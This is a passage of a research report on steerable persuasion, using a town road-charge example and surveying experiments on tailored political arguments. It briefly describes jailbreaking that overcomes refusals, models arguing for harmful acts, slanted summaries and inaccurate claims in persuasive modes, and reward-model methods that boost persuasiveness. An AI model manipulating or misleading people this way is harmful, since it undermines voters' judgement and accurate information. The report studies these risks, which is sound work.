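# Dual-use risks of steerable persuasion: language models that write audience-tailored arguments for contested policies

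## What steerable persuasion is and why it raises a dual-use question

Steerable persuasion is the use of a large language model to write arguments for whichever side of a question, and whichever audience, its user names. A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write in reply to instructions. Campaigns, governments and charities have long paid people to write such arguments. A language model does it in seconds, and the same model will serve opposing clients. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) surveyed experiments on political messages, health campaigns, marketing and charity appeals, and found that these systems have frequently matched or beaten human persuaders. In politics, this ability raises the dual-use question, familiar from other technologies, of whether society can have the good uses without the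 bad ones.

### A vote on a road charge

Suppose a town is about to vote on charging drivers to enter its centre on weekdays. Commuters who drive in, shopkeepers in the centre and residents there have the most at stake. A campaigner asks a language model for a leaflet supporting the charge for each group. Commuters read about shorter journeys and extra buses funded by the revenue, shopkeepers about quicker deliveries, and residents about cleaner air. An opponent then asks the same model for leaflets against the charge. In these, commuters read what five trips a week will cost them over a year, shopkeepers read about customers who will drive to the retail park instead, and residents read about plumbers and carers who will add the charge to their bills.

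The same model wrote every leaflet, and only the instruction changed. A text's stance is the side of a policy question it argues for, and a model is steerable if it changes stance, tone or audience when its user gives a different instruction. Audience tailoring means choosing a text's arguments, values and style to suit a particular group or person. Campaign professionals call this microtargeting, which *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* defines as tailoring messages to an individual or a group to make the messages more persuasive.

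The road charge is a contested policy, meaning that informed people disagree about its effects, about what matters, or both. Some people in the town doubt that traffic will fall. Others expect it to fall but think it unfair that a cleaner should pay the same as a surgeon, and a perfect traffic forecast would not resolve that objection. On a plain matter of fact, such as whether a vaccine contains a microchip, an observer can call persuasion towards the truth good and persuasion away from it bad. The road charge has no such right answer to check the six leaflets against, so nobody can sort them into good and bad by their conclusions alone.

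### Persuasion and manipulation

The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe defines persuasion as "a successful intentional effort at influencing another's mental state through communication", and adds that the other person must keep some freedom. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, the philosopher Robin McKenna (2025) examines each part of this definition. Persuasion must succeed, so a leaflet that changes nobody's mind is only an attempt. It must also be intentional, so it isn't persuasion if a commuter happens to be won over by a bus timetable. The change must also go in the intended direction. The condition about freedom separates persuasion from coercion, indoctrination and manipulation, which all bypass the other person's freedom to make up their own mind.

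Researchers at Google DeepMind use the words differently in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). They define persuasion as influence that a person could resist, and treat manipulation as one form of it. Rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The disagreement with O'Keefe is mostly about labels, since both accounts distinguish influence that works through a person's judgement from influence that bypasses it. For clarity, this report keeps the terms separate. Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication they are free to reject. Manipulation means influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing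 their judgement, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect.

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation does process harm because it damages a person's autonomy, even if everything turns out well. Rational persuasion does no process harm, but it can still do outcome harm. In their example, good arguments convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal, and that person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. An honest leaflet about the road charge can likewise help bring about a bad policy.

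Tailoring an argument to its audience is not in itself manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalisation lowest among persuasive mechanisms for risk of harm. For example, someone who wants more people to travel by train may fairly mention speed to people in a hurry and emissions to people who worry about the climate. McKenna defends a bolder case, in which a speaker presents climate change to conservatives as an opportunity for business innovation. If that framing removes a barrier to their weighing the scientific evidence, their change of mind is rational because it rests on that evidence.

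A leaflet is harder to classify when every sentence in it is true but it omits relevant facts. Suppose the council's own study forecasts quicker deliveries but also a loss of customers who drive. The leaflet for shopkeepers in favour of the charge mentions the deliveries but not the lost customers, and the one for commuters mentions the buses but not the yearly bill. Both leaflets seem to fit the literal definition of persuasion, because they contain no false statements and give readers reasons they can inspect and reject.

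Several authors disagree with that verdict. McKenna holds that it is manipulative to claim to be setting out the plain facts while presenting a highly selective subset of them. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the mechanisms of harmful persuasion because it draws attention away from facts that may matter more. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists stressing a policy's costs while ignoring its benefits as a form of political bias. *RCMN* (2026), a scheme for classifying misleading public messages, offers the most useful standard. It defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence and context warrant, whether or not each statement is true.

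If that standard were applied strictly, though, most election leaflets and every closing speech by a defence lawyer would fail it. Experimenters tend to use a different one. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested one of Google's models and gave one-sided information to all participants, including a comparison group that read static cards and never used the model. They treated one-sidedness as the baseline and looked for specific manipulative tactics beyond it.

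The better way to tell persuasion from manipulation is to ask what readers have been led to think they are reading. A shopkeeper who picks up a leaflet headed "Vote Yes" knows that it gives one side and can look for the other. If the same sentences appear under the town's crest, with the heading "What the charge means for your shop", the shopkeeper will probably assume they give the full picture. That is manipulation even though each sentence is true, because it deceives the shopkeeper about whether anything has been left out. The problem is worse with a chatbot, because users who expect a neutral assistant may not know that somebody has told it which side to take. Tailoring also removes a safeguard. When the whole town gets the same leaflet, a neighbour can point out what is missing, but people who know the missing fact may never see a leaflet written for somebody else.

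Language models lean in this way even when they aren't told to slant anything. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 model configurations six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, and asked for a short summary to help a particular person decide. Each of the 160 invented scenarios had two versions. One asked for a neutral summary, and the other named an institution and its goal, such as raising enrolment, without saying how to pursue it. The models rarely dropped facts. In the worst performer, the balance moved towards the favourable side by about one fact in every eleven scenarios. Order and wording changed much more consistently. Under the institutional goal, all 12 tended to put favourable facts earlier and to describe the evidence in terms that favoured the goal, as when a cost of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900". A fact-checker checking such a text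 sentence by sentence would miss most of the slant. The test probably understates how much a campaign leaflet would omit, since a request to summarise six supplied facts gives a model little reason to leave any out.

### Dual use, capability and willingness

A tool is dual-use when the same ability can serve beneficial and harmful ends. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) gives helping people to quit smoking as a beneficial use of persuasion and large-scale political manipulation as a harmful one. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) contrasts talking people out of conspiracy theories with steering their votes or swindling them. In the town, the council could use a model to explain to each group, in terms it cares about, what the charge will bring and what it will cost. A lobby could use the same model to keep each group from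 noticing the part that will hurt it. Both uses require knowing what shopkeepers, for example, worry about and which words they trust. Michiel Bakker and colleagues built a system for a task that requires the same kind of knowledge, writing statements that people who disagree can all endorse.

Calling a tool dual-use is only a weak criticism, since kitchen knives are dual-use too. The hard questions are how large the harms are, who can cause them, and whether anyone can block the bad uses while keeping the good ones.

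The last question depends largely on the difference between capability, which is what a model can do when made to try, and willingness, which is whether it complies with a given request. If the model declines to write the leaflets against the road charge, it may be unable to write them, or its developer may have trained it to refuse. The two cases look much the same from the outside.

Kowal and colleagues built a test that measures a model's willingness to persuade by counting its attempts, whether or not they succeed. One model plays the persuader, another plays a person who starts out disagreeing, and a third judges whether each message tries to change that person's mind. The 600 topics range from harmless facts to plainly harmful acts. Many models often argued for harmful things that they would refuse to help with directly. Jailbreaking, which means getting round a model's training to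 refuse, increased the number of attempts, so a refusal that jailbreaking can overcome is not evidence that the model lacks the ability.

A model's willingness to attempt persuasion is also weak evidence that it will succeed. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

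### How experiments measure persuasion

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from one basic design. Researchers recruit people online and ask how far they agree with a policy statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns each person at random either to a conversation with a model that has instructions to argue for a fixed stance or to a control group. Afterwards everybody rates the statement again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between them at the end is down to the conversation. The result is the attitude shift:

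attitude shift = average agreement after the persuasive message − average agreement in the control group

Suppose commuters start at 40 on the road charge, those who talk to the persuasive model finish at 49, and those in the control group finish at 41. The attitude shift is 8 points, the difference between the two groups' final scores. The control group's 1-point rise might come from that week's news or from answering the same question twice.

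The control group often has a conversation too, but on a harmless subject, such as travel in *DeliberationBench* (2026). Half of that study's twelve topics concerned dealings between people and chatbots, and merely chatting with a chatbot might have changed participants' opinions on those topics.

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults on a politically balanced set of 707 issues. Attitudes shifted by an average of 9.4 points across the conditions tested. Leaflets like the ones in the town would shift attitudes less, since a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

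A shift on the scale is easy to mistake for a shift in the share of supporters. If ten voters all move from 35 to 45, the attitude shift is 10 points, but all ten still oppose the charge. The same shift from 45 to 55 would turn all ten into supporters. Simon likens a shift of about ten points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and coming out lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

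In the first two experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the models moved agreement by 13.9 points on average. Of the people who had opposed the stance, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, against 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the type of persuader. These percentages are not adjusted against a control group, so some of these people might have changed their minds anyway. The gap between models and humans is a safer finding than the percentages themselves.

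Neither number measures votes, so *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* measured attitudes and support for candidates with matching views separately. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) counts persuaded voters instead of points, and starts from the fact that voters have to receive a message before they can accept it.

### Three claims

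The worry about steerable persuasion combines three claims. They need different evidence, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

1. Steerable persuasion can lower social welfare, meaning a measure of how well off a whole population is, built from the welfare of its members by a stated rule. The claim is that in some realistic circumstances a town with the tool would choose a policy that leaves its people worse off than the one it would have chosen without it. It would fail if voters reliably kept the good arguments and threw out the bad, so that more persuasion only ever improved their choices. Evidence that the shifts are too small or too brief to change the result of any real vote would leave it true on paper and unimportant in practice.

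2. The danger does not belong to one political side. Whatever harm one campaign can do with the tool, its opponents can do harm of the same kind. This does not require both sides to use it equally often or equally badly. A large and lasting asymmetry would count against it: models that argue far better for one side's policies, say, or that comply with one side's requests and refuse the other's. So would voters on one side who are much easier to move.

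3. The ability to do the benign task brings the ability to do its opposite. A model that can find the arguments that win shopkeepers over to the road charge can also find the ones that turn them against it, with a new instruction and no further training. A refusal is no counterexample, since it shows only what the model is willing to do. A real counterexample would be a model that argues one stance well and the reverse badly, even after somebody has made a serious effort to get its best work on both.

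## How a model fits an argument to an audience, and what the fitting adds

How much these claims matter in practice depends partly on how much tailoring helps a campaign. If a leaflet written for shopkeepers persuades many more of them than a general leaflet does, detailed voter data becomes a serious source of power. If a good general leaflet works just as well, there is more reason to worry about how persuasive models are with any reader, and about what a campaign can hide by sending different leaflets to different people.

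### Describing the reader in the instruction

The simplest way to tailor an argument is to describe its reader in the prompt. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, built a web application that did this automatically. American participants answered questions about ten traits, including age, religion, occupation and party. The application then passed some of the answers to GPT-4, the strongest publicly available model at the time, which wrote each person a new argument of about 200 words. Its instructions were to choose arguments, tone and style to suit the traits without mentioning them, so that readers would not notice the tailoring.

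Other researchers have given models more revealing information. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes experiments in which Matz and colleagues matched messages to people's personality traits or political ideology. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model each participant's starting score on the issue and the participant's own explanation of it. That should be much more useful to a persuader than a list of traits. A commuter who writes "I'd pay it if the buses ran after seven" has named the argument that might work. A persuader who knew only that the commuter was 52 and voted Labour would have to guess it.

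The guess comes from associations in the model's training text between opinions and kinds of people, and those associations can be crude. Hackenburg and Margetts cite an evaluation of nine models in which none accurately reproduced the spread of political opinion within 22 American demographic groups. They also suspect that training on human feedback, which developers use to make chatbots helpful, pushes a model towards the most common view in each group. A leaflet written for a typical 52-year-old Labour voter could therefore seem like a caricature to a real one.

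### Starting from values the reader already holds

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy from moral values the audience already holds, even when the speaker supports it because of other values. The social scientists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested the technique years before chatbots could write such arguments. Stanford News (2015) reported that conservatives found an argument for same-sex marriage less persuasive when it appealed to fairness and equality than when it appealed to values they held more strongly. The researchers found a similar pattern among conservatives on national health insurance, and among liberals on military spending and making English the official language of the United States.

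The road charge lends itself to the same treatment. A leaflet for readers who care most about fairness and protecting people from harm might run:

> Children at the school on the high street breathe the exhaust of cars that are only passing through. Many of their families don't own a car. Under a weekday charge, the people who cause the harm would help pay to reduce it.

A leaflet for readers who care more about loyalty and order might run:

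> Our grandparents built this town centre around a market and a church, and today traffic from elsewhere uses it as a short cut. People who use our streets should pay their share of looking after them, and a weekday charge puts the town first.

Both leaflets argue for the same charge on the same drivers. Willer told Stanford News that moral reframing "is not intuitive to people", who tend to make the moral arguments they themselves believe. A campaigner who supports the charge to protect children's lungs may never think of the second leaflet, but a model will write it on request.

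In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, however, models told to use moral reframing persuaded people significantly less than models simply told to be persuasive. Feinberg and Willer compared one moral argument with another, so their findings don't conflict with this result. The models simply told to be persuasive could use any facts, prices and forecasts, and facts turned out to work well. Models may also be worse than people at moral reframing, perhaps because readers expect less empathy from a machine, so the result does not show that the technique fails when people use it on each other.

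### Rewriting an argument that failed

A campaign may have an argument that works on its supporters but fails with everyone else. El Baff, Al Khatib and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Argument Effectiveness Across Ideologies using Instruction-tuned Large Language Models*, collected arguments from the website debate.org that had failed with readers of a particular ideology. They used language models to produce about 30,000 new versions, focusing closely on style. They tried three methods: asking for a rewrite without examples, asking for one with a few examples, and steering, which usually means adjusting a model's internal calculations while it writes.

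Human readers and model judges both clearly preferred the rewritten arguments. The models naturally tended to improve arguments more for liberal readers, so a campaign aimed at conservatives might have to work harder for the same result. Readers can also prefer one text to another without changing their attitude to the policy, as when a shopkeeper thinks the second draft of a leaflet is much better than the first but still votes against the charge it supports.

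### Predicting objections before writing

A good debater works out what the other side will say before writing a word. Hu (2026), in *ARGUS*, turned that habit into a procedure of five steps, with a language model carrying out each one:

1. The system analyses the claim it has to support or attack, searches the web if it needs facts, and identifies the assumptions behind the claim.
2. It writes a profile of the audience. The profile covers their likely positions, the belief behind each position, the emotional themes that move them and the values they hold, with suggestions for reconciling those values with the argument.
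3. It plans the text topic by topic. Each topic gets a main form of appeal (logic, emotion, credibility or evidence), a set of claims, any evidence from a further search, and an objection to answer in advance.
4. It writes the argument from the plan.
5. It scores the draft, revises the weakest aspects and keeps the best version.

Hu calls the second step theory of mind, the psychologists' term for working out what other people believe and want. In one example, the system had to argue that autonomous cars have safety algorithms. It predicted that doubters would dismiss "safety algorithm" as a marketing phrase, so it defined the term first and then described the braking and fault-detection systems that fit the definition. Hu acknowledges that the method is dual-use and that working from a reader's beliefs and emotional triggers raises the risk of misuse.

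The tests compared ARGUS with four simpler procedures on three sets of debate topics, mostly with another model, GPT-5.4, as the judge. When GPT-5-mini did the writing, ARGUS won between 58 and 83 per cent of its head-to-head comparisons, while a single request for a persuasive text won fewer than 5 per cent. These win rates overstate the advantage, because when the judge scored each text separately for persuasiveness from 0 to 5, the two methods were never more than about 0.3 points apart. When the judge played a reader who disagreed, it gave ARGUS an average of 7.75 out of 10 for changing that reader's mind and the single request 7.35. Three human annotators also ranked the ARGUS arguments first overall on a sample of 30 topics, but their rankings don't show whether the arguments persuaded them.

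Removing the final revisions hurt the results most, and removing the plan hurt them more than removing the reader profile, so the profile was not the main source of the advantage either. ARGUS builds this profile from the topic and the assigned stance, without data about any individual. For the road charge, it would predict the objections of opponents in general, which a good general leaflet would also answer.

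### Learning from what changed people's minds

All these methods rely on a model's own prediction of what will work. Hackenburg and colleagues instead used evidence of what had worked. They trained models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Reward models usually predict how highly people will rate a text, but this one predicted how far a reply would change a person's mind.

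At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the person saw only the one with the highest score. This required no change to the persuading model. It made a version of Llama 3.1 small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so controlling the largest models may not be enough to control persuasion.

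A reward model of this kind finds replies that persuade people in general. To tailor replies, the researchers trained another version that also used each participant's attitude, reasons, demographic traits and politics. This version could learn, for example, that a reply about cost persuades one kind of person more than another.

### What tailoring could add

An example shows when any of these methods should help. Suppose half the voters are commuters and half are shopkeepers, and a campaign for the road charge has two possible messages. The message about shorter journeys would shift commuters by 8 points and shopkeepers by 6. The message about quicker deliveries would shift commuters by 5 points and shopkeepers by 8. If everyone gets the same message, the one about journeys works better, with an average shift of 7 points. If each group gets the message that shifts it most, the average is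 8, so tailoring adds 1 point.

In general, for a campaign that knows how each group will react:

gain from tailoring = average over all voters of (shift from the best message for their group − shift from the best general message)

The gain from tailoring cannot be negative, because the campaign could still send the general message to everyone. It is large only if groups respond best to different messages. If commuters and shopkeepers both responded best to the message about journeys, tailoring would add nothing, however much data the campaign held.

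A campaign that has to guess can do worse than a general leaflet. If it sends the deliveries message to commuters and the journeys message to shopkeepers, the average shift falls to 5.5 points. Tailoring therefore works only if people react differently to the same argument and the persuader can tell who will react in which way. Hackenburg and Margetts point to a body of research suggesting that such differences are rare, and that persuasive political messages tend to move people of all kinds in broadly similar ways.

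### Tailored arguments against general ones

Four sets of experiments tested whether language models can achieve this gain in practice: Hackenburg and Margetts's study, the *Levers* study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* by Francesco Salvi and colleagues. The last column of the table compares tailored text with general text from the same kind of model.

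| Study | Participants | Models | Format | What the model knew | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587, US | GPT-4, July 2023 | One message | One to nine personal traits | −1.4 points, not significant |
| *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* | 900, US | GPT-4, December 2023 to April 2024 | Ten-minute debate | Six personal traits | 48.7% higher odds of agreement, not significant |
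| *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* | 1,862 and 1,819, US | GPT-4, May 2024 | One message | Demographic and political traits | None found |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977, UK | 19 models, up to May 2025 | Conversation | Attitude and reasons, sometimes traits too | +0.43 points |

Only the largest study found a statistically significant gain, and it was small. A difference is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time.

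Hackenburg and Margetts gave one group a general message, a second group a message tailored to their real traits, and a third a message tailored to traits they did not have, and compared all three with a control group. Averaged over four issues, the general message shifted attitudes by 6.20 points, the correctly tailored one by 4.83 and the wrongly tailored one by 3.12. The wrongly tailored message had significantly less effect than the general one, about half as much. The gap between the general and correctly tailored messages could easily be due to chance.

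That is roughly the result we would expect from the arithmetic if a model knows something about its readers but not enough. On support for NATO, correctly tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than wrongly tailored ones (5.62 points against 0.96), but the general message was more persuasive than either (8.37). On sanctions against China, the general message was also significantly more persuasive than the tailored one (11.94 points against 7.29). Messages based on nine traits were no more persuasive than messages based on one. Readers of correctly tailored messages were slightly more likely to say that the text would appeal to people like themselves, and slightly more likely to suspect that an AI had written it.

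The experiments in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* covered immigration and the place of teachers' political views in school. Treated participants received arguments against their initial position. Some read a general message, some read a tailored one, and others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, which encourages people to find their own reasons to change. Attitudes generally moved by 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear advantage for the tailored message. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they could have missed a 1-point gain from tailoring, which would have been at least a quarter of the total effect.

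In the largest study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried tailoring by instruction, by training on personal data and by the personalised reward model. Together these methods added 0.43 points (margin of error 0.22 to 0.64) to the 8.5-point effect without tailoring, an increase of about a twentieth. No method ever added more than 1 point. The two null results are consistent with a gain this small, because neither study had enough participants to detect it.

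### The 81 per cent figure

People who think tailoring works well often cite *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In that experiment, each participant debated either GPT-4 or another person, arguing an assigned side of a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 per cent higher than when they debated a person who lacked them. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the probability rose by less than 81.2 per cent. Leaving aside ties, GPT-4 with personal data was the more persuasive opponent 64.4 per cent of the time.

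The 81.2 per cent figure is weak evidence about tailoring because it reflects two changes, replacing a human with a machine and giving the machine personal data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of tailoring. The original article reported a significant difference between the two, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7 per cent increase in the odds, with a margin of error from a 2.9 per cent decrease to a 127.6 per cent increase. The true gain might be large or zero, and Salvi and colleagues now say this comparison cannot establish that tailoring helps.

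*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared a month after the correction, repeats the misreading. It describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive and gives 81.2 per cent as the gain over a persuader without personal data.

### Why the results still differ

Even after the correction, the debate experiment's best estimate is more favourable to tailoring than the others. One likely reason is that untailored arguments were less persuasive there. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and participants spent the debate defending the opposite side, which tends to harden opinions. Without personal data, GPT-4 did about as well as a human opponent, and participants on average moved away from its position. This left tailoring more room for improvement than in the *Levers* study, where models without personal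 data already moved people by 8.5 points.

A leaflet for a 52-year-old Labour voter can be tailored only with information the model had beforehand. In a conversation, the commuter can say that the real problem is getting home after a late shift, and the model can answer that point with or without a profile. The untailored conversations in the *Levers* study therefore already contained a good deal of fitting. The 0.43 points measure only what personal data added to those conversations, which is less than the full effect of adapting to the reader.

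It is also unclear whether the tailored texts made different arguments or the same arguments in different words. When Argyle and colleagues had a model reduce each text to its core argument, the summaries for general and tailored messages overlapped heavily. This kept the quality of the arguments similar between groups, as they intended, but it also means that they tested tailored presentation more than tailored content. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in writing style between GPT-4 with and without personal data, and suggested that any benefit came from raising different issues. If that is right, a test that holds the arguments constant removes the part of tailoring most likely to work.

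Researchers also dispute the choice of personal data. In a published response to Hackenburg and Margetts, Teeny and Matz argued that a null result was predictable with simple demographic facts, and that rich psychological traits would work better. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that real campaigns have access to these data. They agreed that GPT-4 had tailored its messages only slightly and that their result does not rule out effective tailoring by AI. Their defence is strong for a campaign that works from a voter file, but weaker for a company that may have learned someone's anxieties and habits of thought from months of chatbot conversations.

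Studies that match messages to people's psychology do report more success, but many of them measure something other than attitude change. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found small, consistent benefits from matching political advertisements to personality across four studies. It calculated that typical matching would persuade about 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. However, it counted people as persuaded if they rated an advertisement above the midpoint of a persuasiveness scale, and people can rate an advertisement highly without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which reviews this research, also treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes. The experiments by Matz and colleagues are harder to dismiss because, according to *Tailored to you*, matched messages also raised people's willingness to pay or donate.

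All this evidence comes from models that are now old. Even *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used models available in August 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. A stronger model might assess its readers more accurately, so Hackenburg and Margetts suggest treating their result as a lower bound. But a stronger model would probably write better general arguments too, so the gap between tailored and general arguments would not necessarily grow.

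### What persuades more than tailoring, and its cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues set out to compare tailoring with the other ways of making a model more persuasive. Their estimates put it near the bottom:

| Change | Effect on attitude shift |
|---|---|
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 points, not significant |
| Tailoring to personal data | +0.43 points |
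| Reward model choosing replies, leading commercial models | +0.63 points |
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | +1.59 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a bare request to persuade | +2.29 points |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | +2.32 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with the August 2024 version | +3.50 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in post-training, the training a developer gives a model after its initial training on a large body of text. OpenAI's changes to post-training between the two releases therefore increased persuasiveness about eight times as much as personal data did. OpenAI does not publish the details, so nobody outside the company can say which change was responsible.

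Most of the changes that worked also made models produce more checkable claims. When told to use evidence, the newer GPT-4o averaged more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across instructions, each extra claim was associated with an additional 0.30 points of attitude shift. The researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, so this is a correlation, but it fits older research in which people moved in the direction of new information whatever their politics.

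A larger share of claims were wrong when models were told to use evidence. The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, accuracy was 62 per cent under the instruction to use evidence and 78 per cent under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell by a similar amount in one version of the experiment, from 70 to 56 per cent. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one, and the reward model that made open models more persuasive made them about 2 points less accurate.

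The researchers then estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would shift attitudes by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average setting. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30 per cent of them would be inaccurate instead of 16 per cent. A voter discussing the road charge would hear about one inaccurate claim from the average system and nearly seven from the most persuasive one. Those seven would be mixed in with about sixteen accurate claims, and the voter would have no easy way to tell them apart.

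The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. One model explicitly told to use made-up information became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all the settings, inaccurate claims had no persuasive advantage after controlling for the total number of claims. A more plausible explanation for the errors is that a model pushed to supply many facts runs out of accurate ones. If so, a campaign could check its facts and keep much of the persuasive effect, but one that doesn't care about accuracy has little reason to, because the errors don't make its arguments less persuasive.

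### Saying different things to different people

All four experiments tested whether tailoring an argument increases its effect on each reader. A campaign can also use tailoring to tell one group something it would not say in front of another. The experiments could not detect any benefit from this second use, because no participant saw what the others had received.

Suppose the road charge would raise £2 million a year. In separate leaflets, the campaign promises commuters that the money will go to buses, shopkeepers that it will cut their local taxes, and residents that it will pay for trees and quieter streets. A general leaflet would have to divide the £2 million between the three groups, but each separate leaflet can promise all of it. Each might persuade its readers no more than a well-written general leaflet would. An experiment would then show no gain from tailoring, even though the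 campaign had promised £6 million and had only £2 million to spend. Whether the town would end up worse off depends on how people vote and what the council then does.

Campaigns could tailor their messages to different audiences long before language models existed, but if a campaign printed three leaflets, a journalist could collect and compare them. Hackenburg and Margetts built an application that wrote a new text for each of thousands of people in real time. Such texts are much harder to collect and compare, even if they are no more persuasive than a general leaflet. Private chatbot conversations are harder still to compare, because the promises in them may depend on what each voter asked.

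Measuring this second use of tailoring would take a different experiment. Researchers would need all the messages from one campaign, so they could add up the promises and check whether the claims could all be true together. They could then show voters the messages their neighbours had received and ask again how they meant to vote. Any fall in support would show how much the campaign had gained by keeping audiences from seeing each other's messages.

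## Why a system that can argue one side can argue the other

A model that can write leaflets for one road-charge campaign already has most of what it needs to write for the opposing campaign, because both tasks require nearly the same knowledge and skills. This is an obstacle for a developer who wants to build a model that argues for only one side.

### The argument premise by premise

The full argument has four premises:

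1. Writing a persuasive case for a policy takes knowledge of the relevant facts and arguments, a working idea of what the audience believes and cares about, and skill in writing.
2. Writing a persuasive case against the policy draws on the same knowledge, the same idea of the audience and the same skill.
3. The stance is only an input. The user names it in the instruction, and nothing in the trained model fixes it beforehand.
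4. Changing the instruction costs almost nothing.

If these premises hold, anyone who can get a good case for a policy from a model can get a case against it with one more request.

Experiments suggest that knowledge matters most to a model's persuasiveness. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) recruited 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had a GPT model try to talk most of them out of it, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The model still reduced belief when they warned people that it would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, told the model to inform rather than persuade, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. The effect shrank substantially only when the model had to persuade without factual evidence and arguments.

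Much of this knowledge is useful for arguing either side. The leaflet against the charge would probably open with the shopkeepers' fear of the retail park, and the leaflet in favour has to answer that fear. Hu's ARGUS system predicts readers' objections before it writes, so it also produces a rough outline of the opposing case.

For general-purpose chatbots, which side to argue is only an input, because they have learned from text on all sides of most public disputes. This is less true of a model that a campaign has trained further on its own speeches and leaflets, since that training would build in some of the campaign's stance. But a campaign would normally start from a general model, and its opponents could start from the same one.

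The premises make it likely that a model able to argue one side has some useful ability to argue the other, but they do not establish that it argues both equally well. A translator who works from French into English knows both languages but may write much better English than French. Some ability on each side is enough to make a persuasive model dual-use. Equal ability matters when considering whether open competition between the two sides would favour one of them.

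*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment with DeepDebater, a program for American school debating. In these debates, one team proposes a plan and the other attacks it. The same small OpenAI model writes for either team, using a library of more than 3 million pieces of evidence from past tournaments. An argument that the plan will do harm has the same structure as an argument that it will do good. Each describes what would happen without the plan, how the plan would change that, what steps would follow and how much the result would matter.

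In 20 simulated debates against cases written by people, DeepDebater won eight of the ten rounds in which it proposed a plan and nine of the ten in which it attacked one. This is reasonable evidence that it can argue both sides, although the judge was another language model. It is only weak evidence that it argues them equally well, because eight wins out of ten is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. Roush and colleagues also had to design separate procedures for the two teams, but once they had done so, switching sides took no extra work.

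### A system for finding agreement

In a chatbot, knowledge, audience and stance are hard to separate. They come apart more clearly in a system that Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built at DeepMind to write statements that a divided group can endorse. Groups of four or five people in Britain each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. The system then worked in four steps:

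1. A language model read the question and the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
2. A reward model read each candidate alongside one person's opinion and predicted how strongly that person would agree with it. It did this for every member of the group.
3. A social welfare function, a formula for combining individual scores into a group score, turned the predictions into one number for each candidate.
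4. The system chose the candidate with the highest number.

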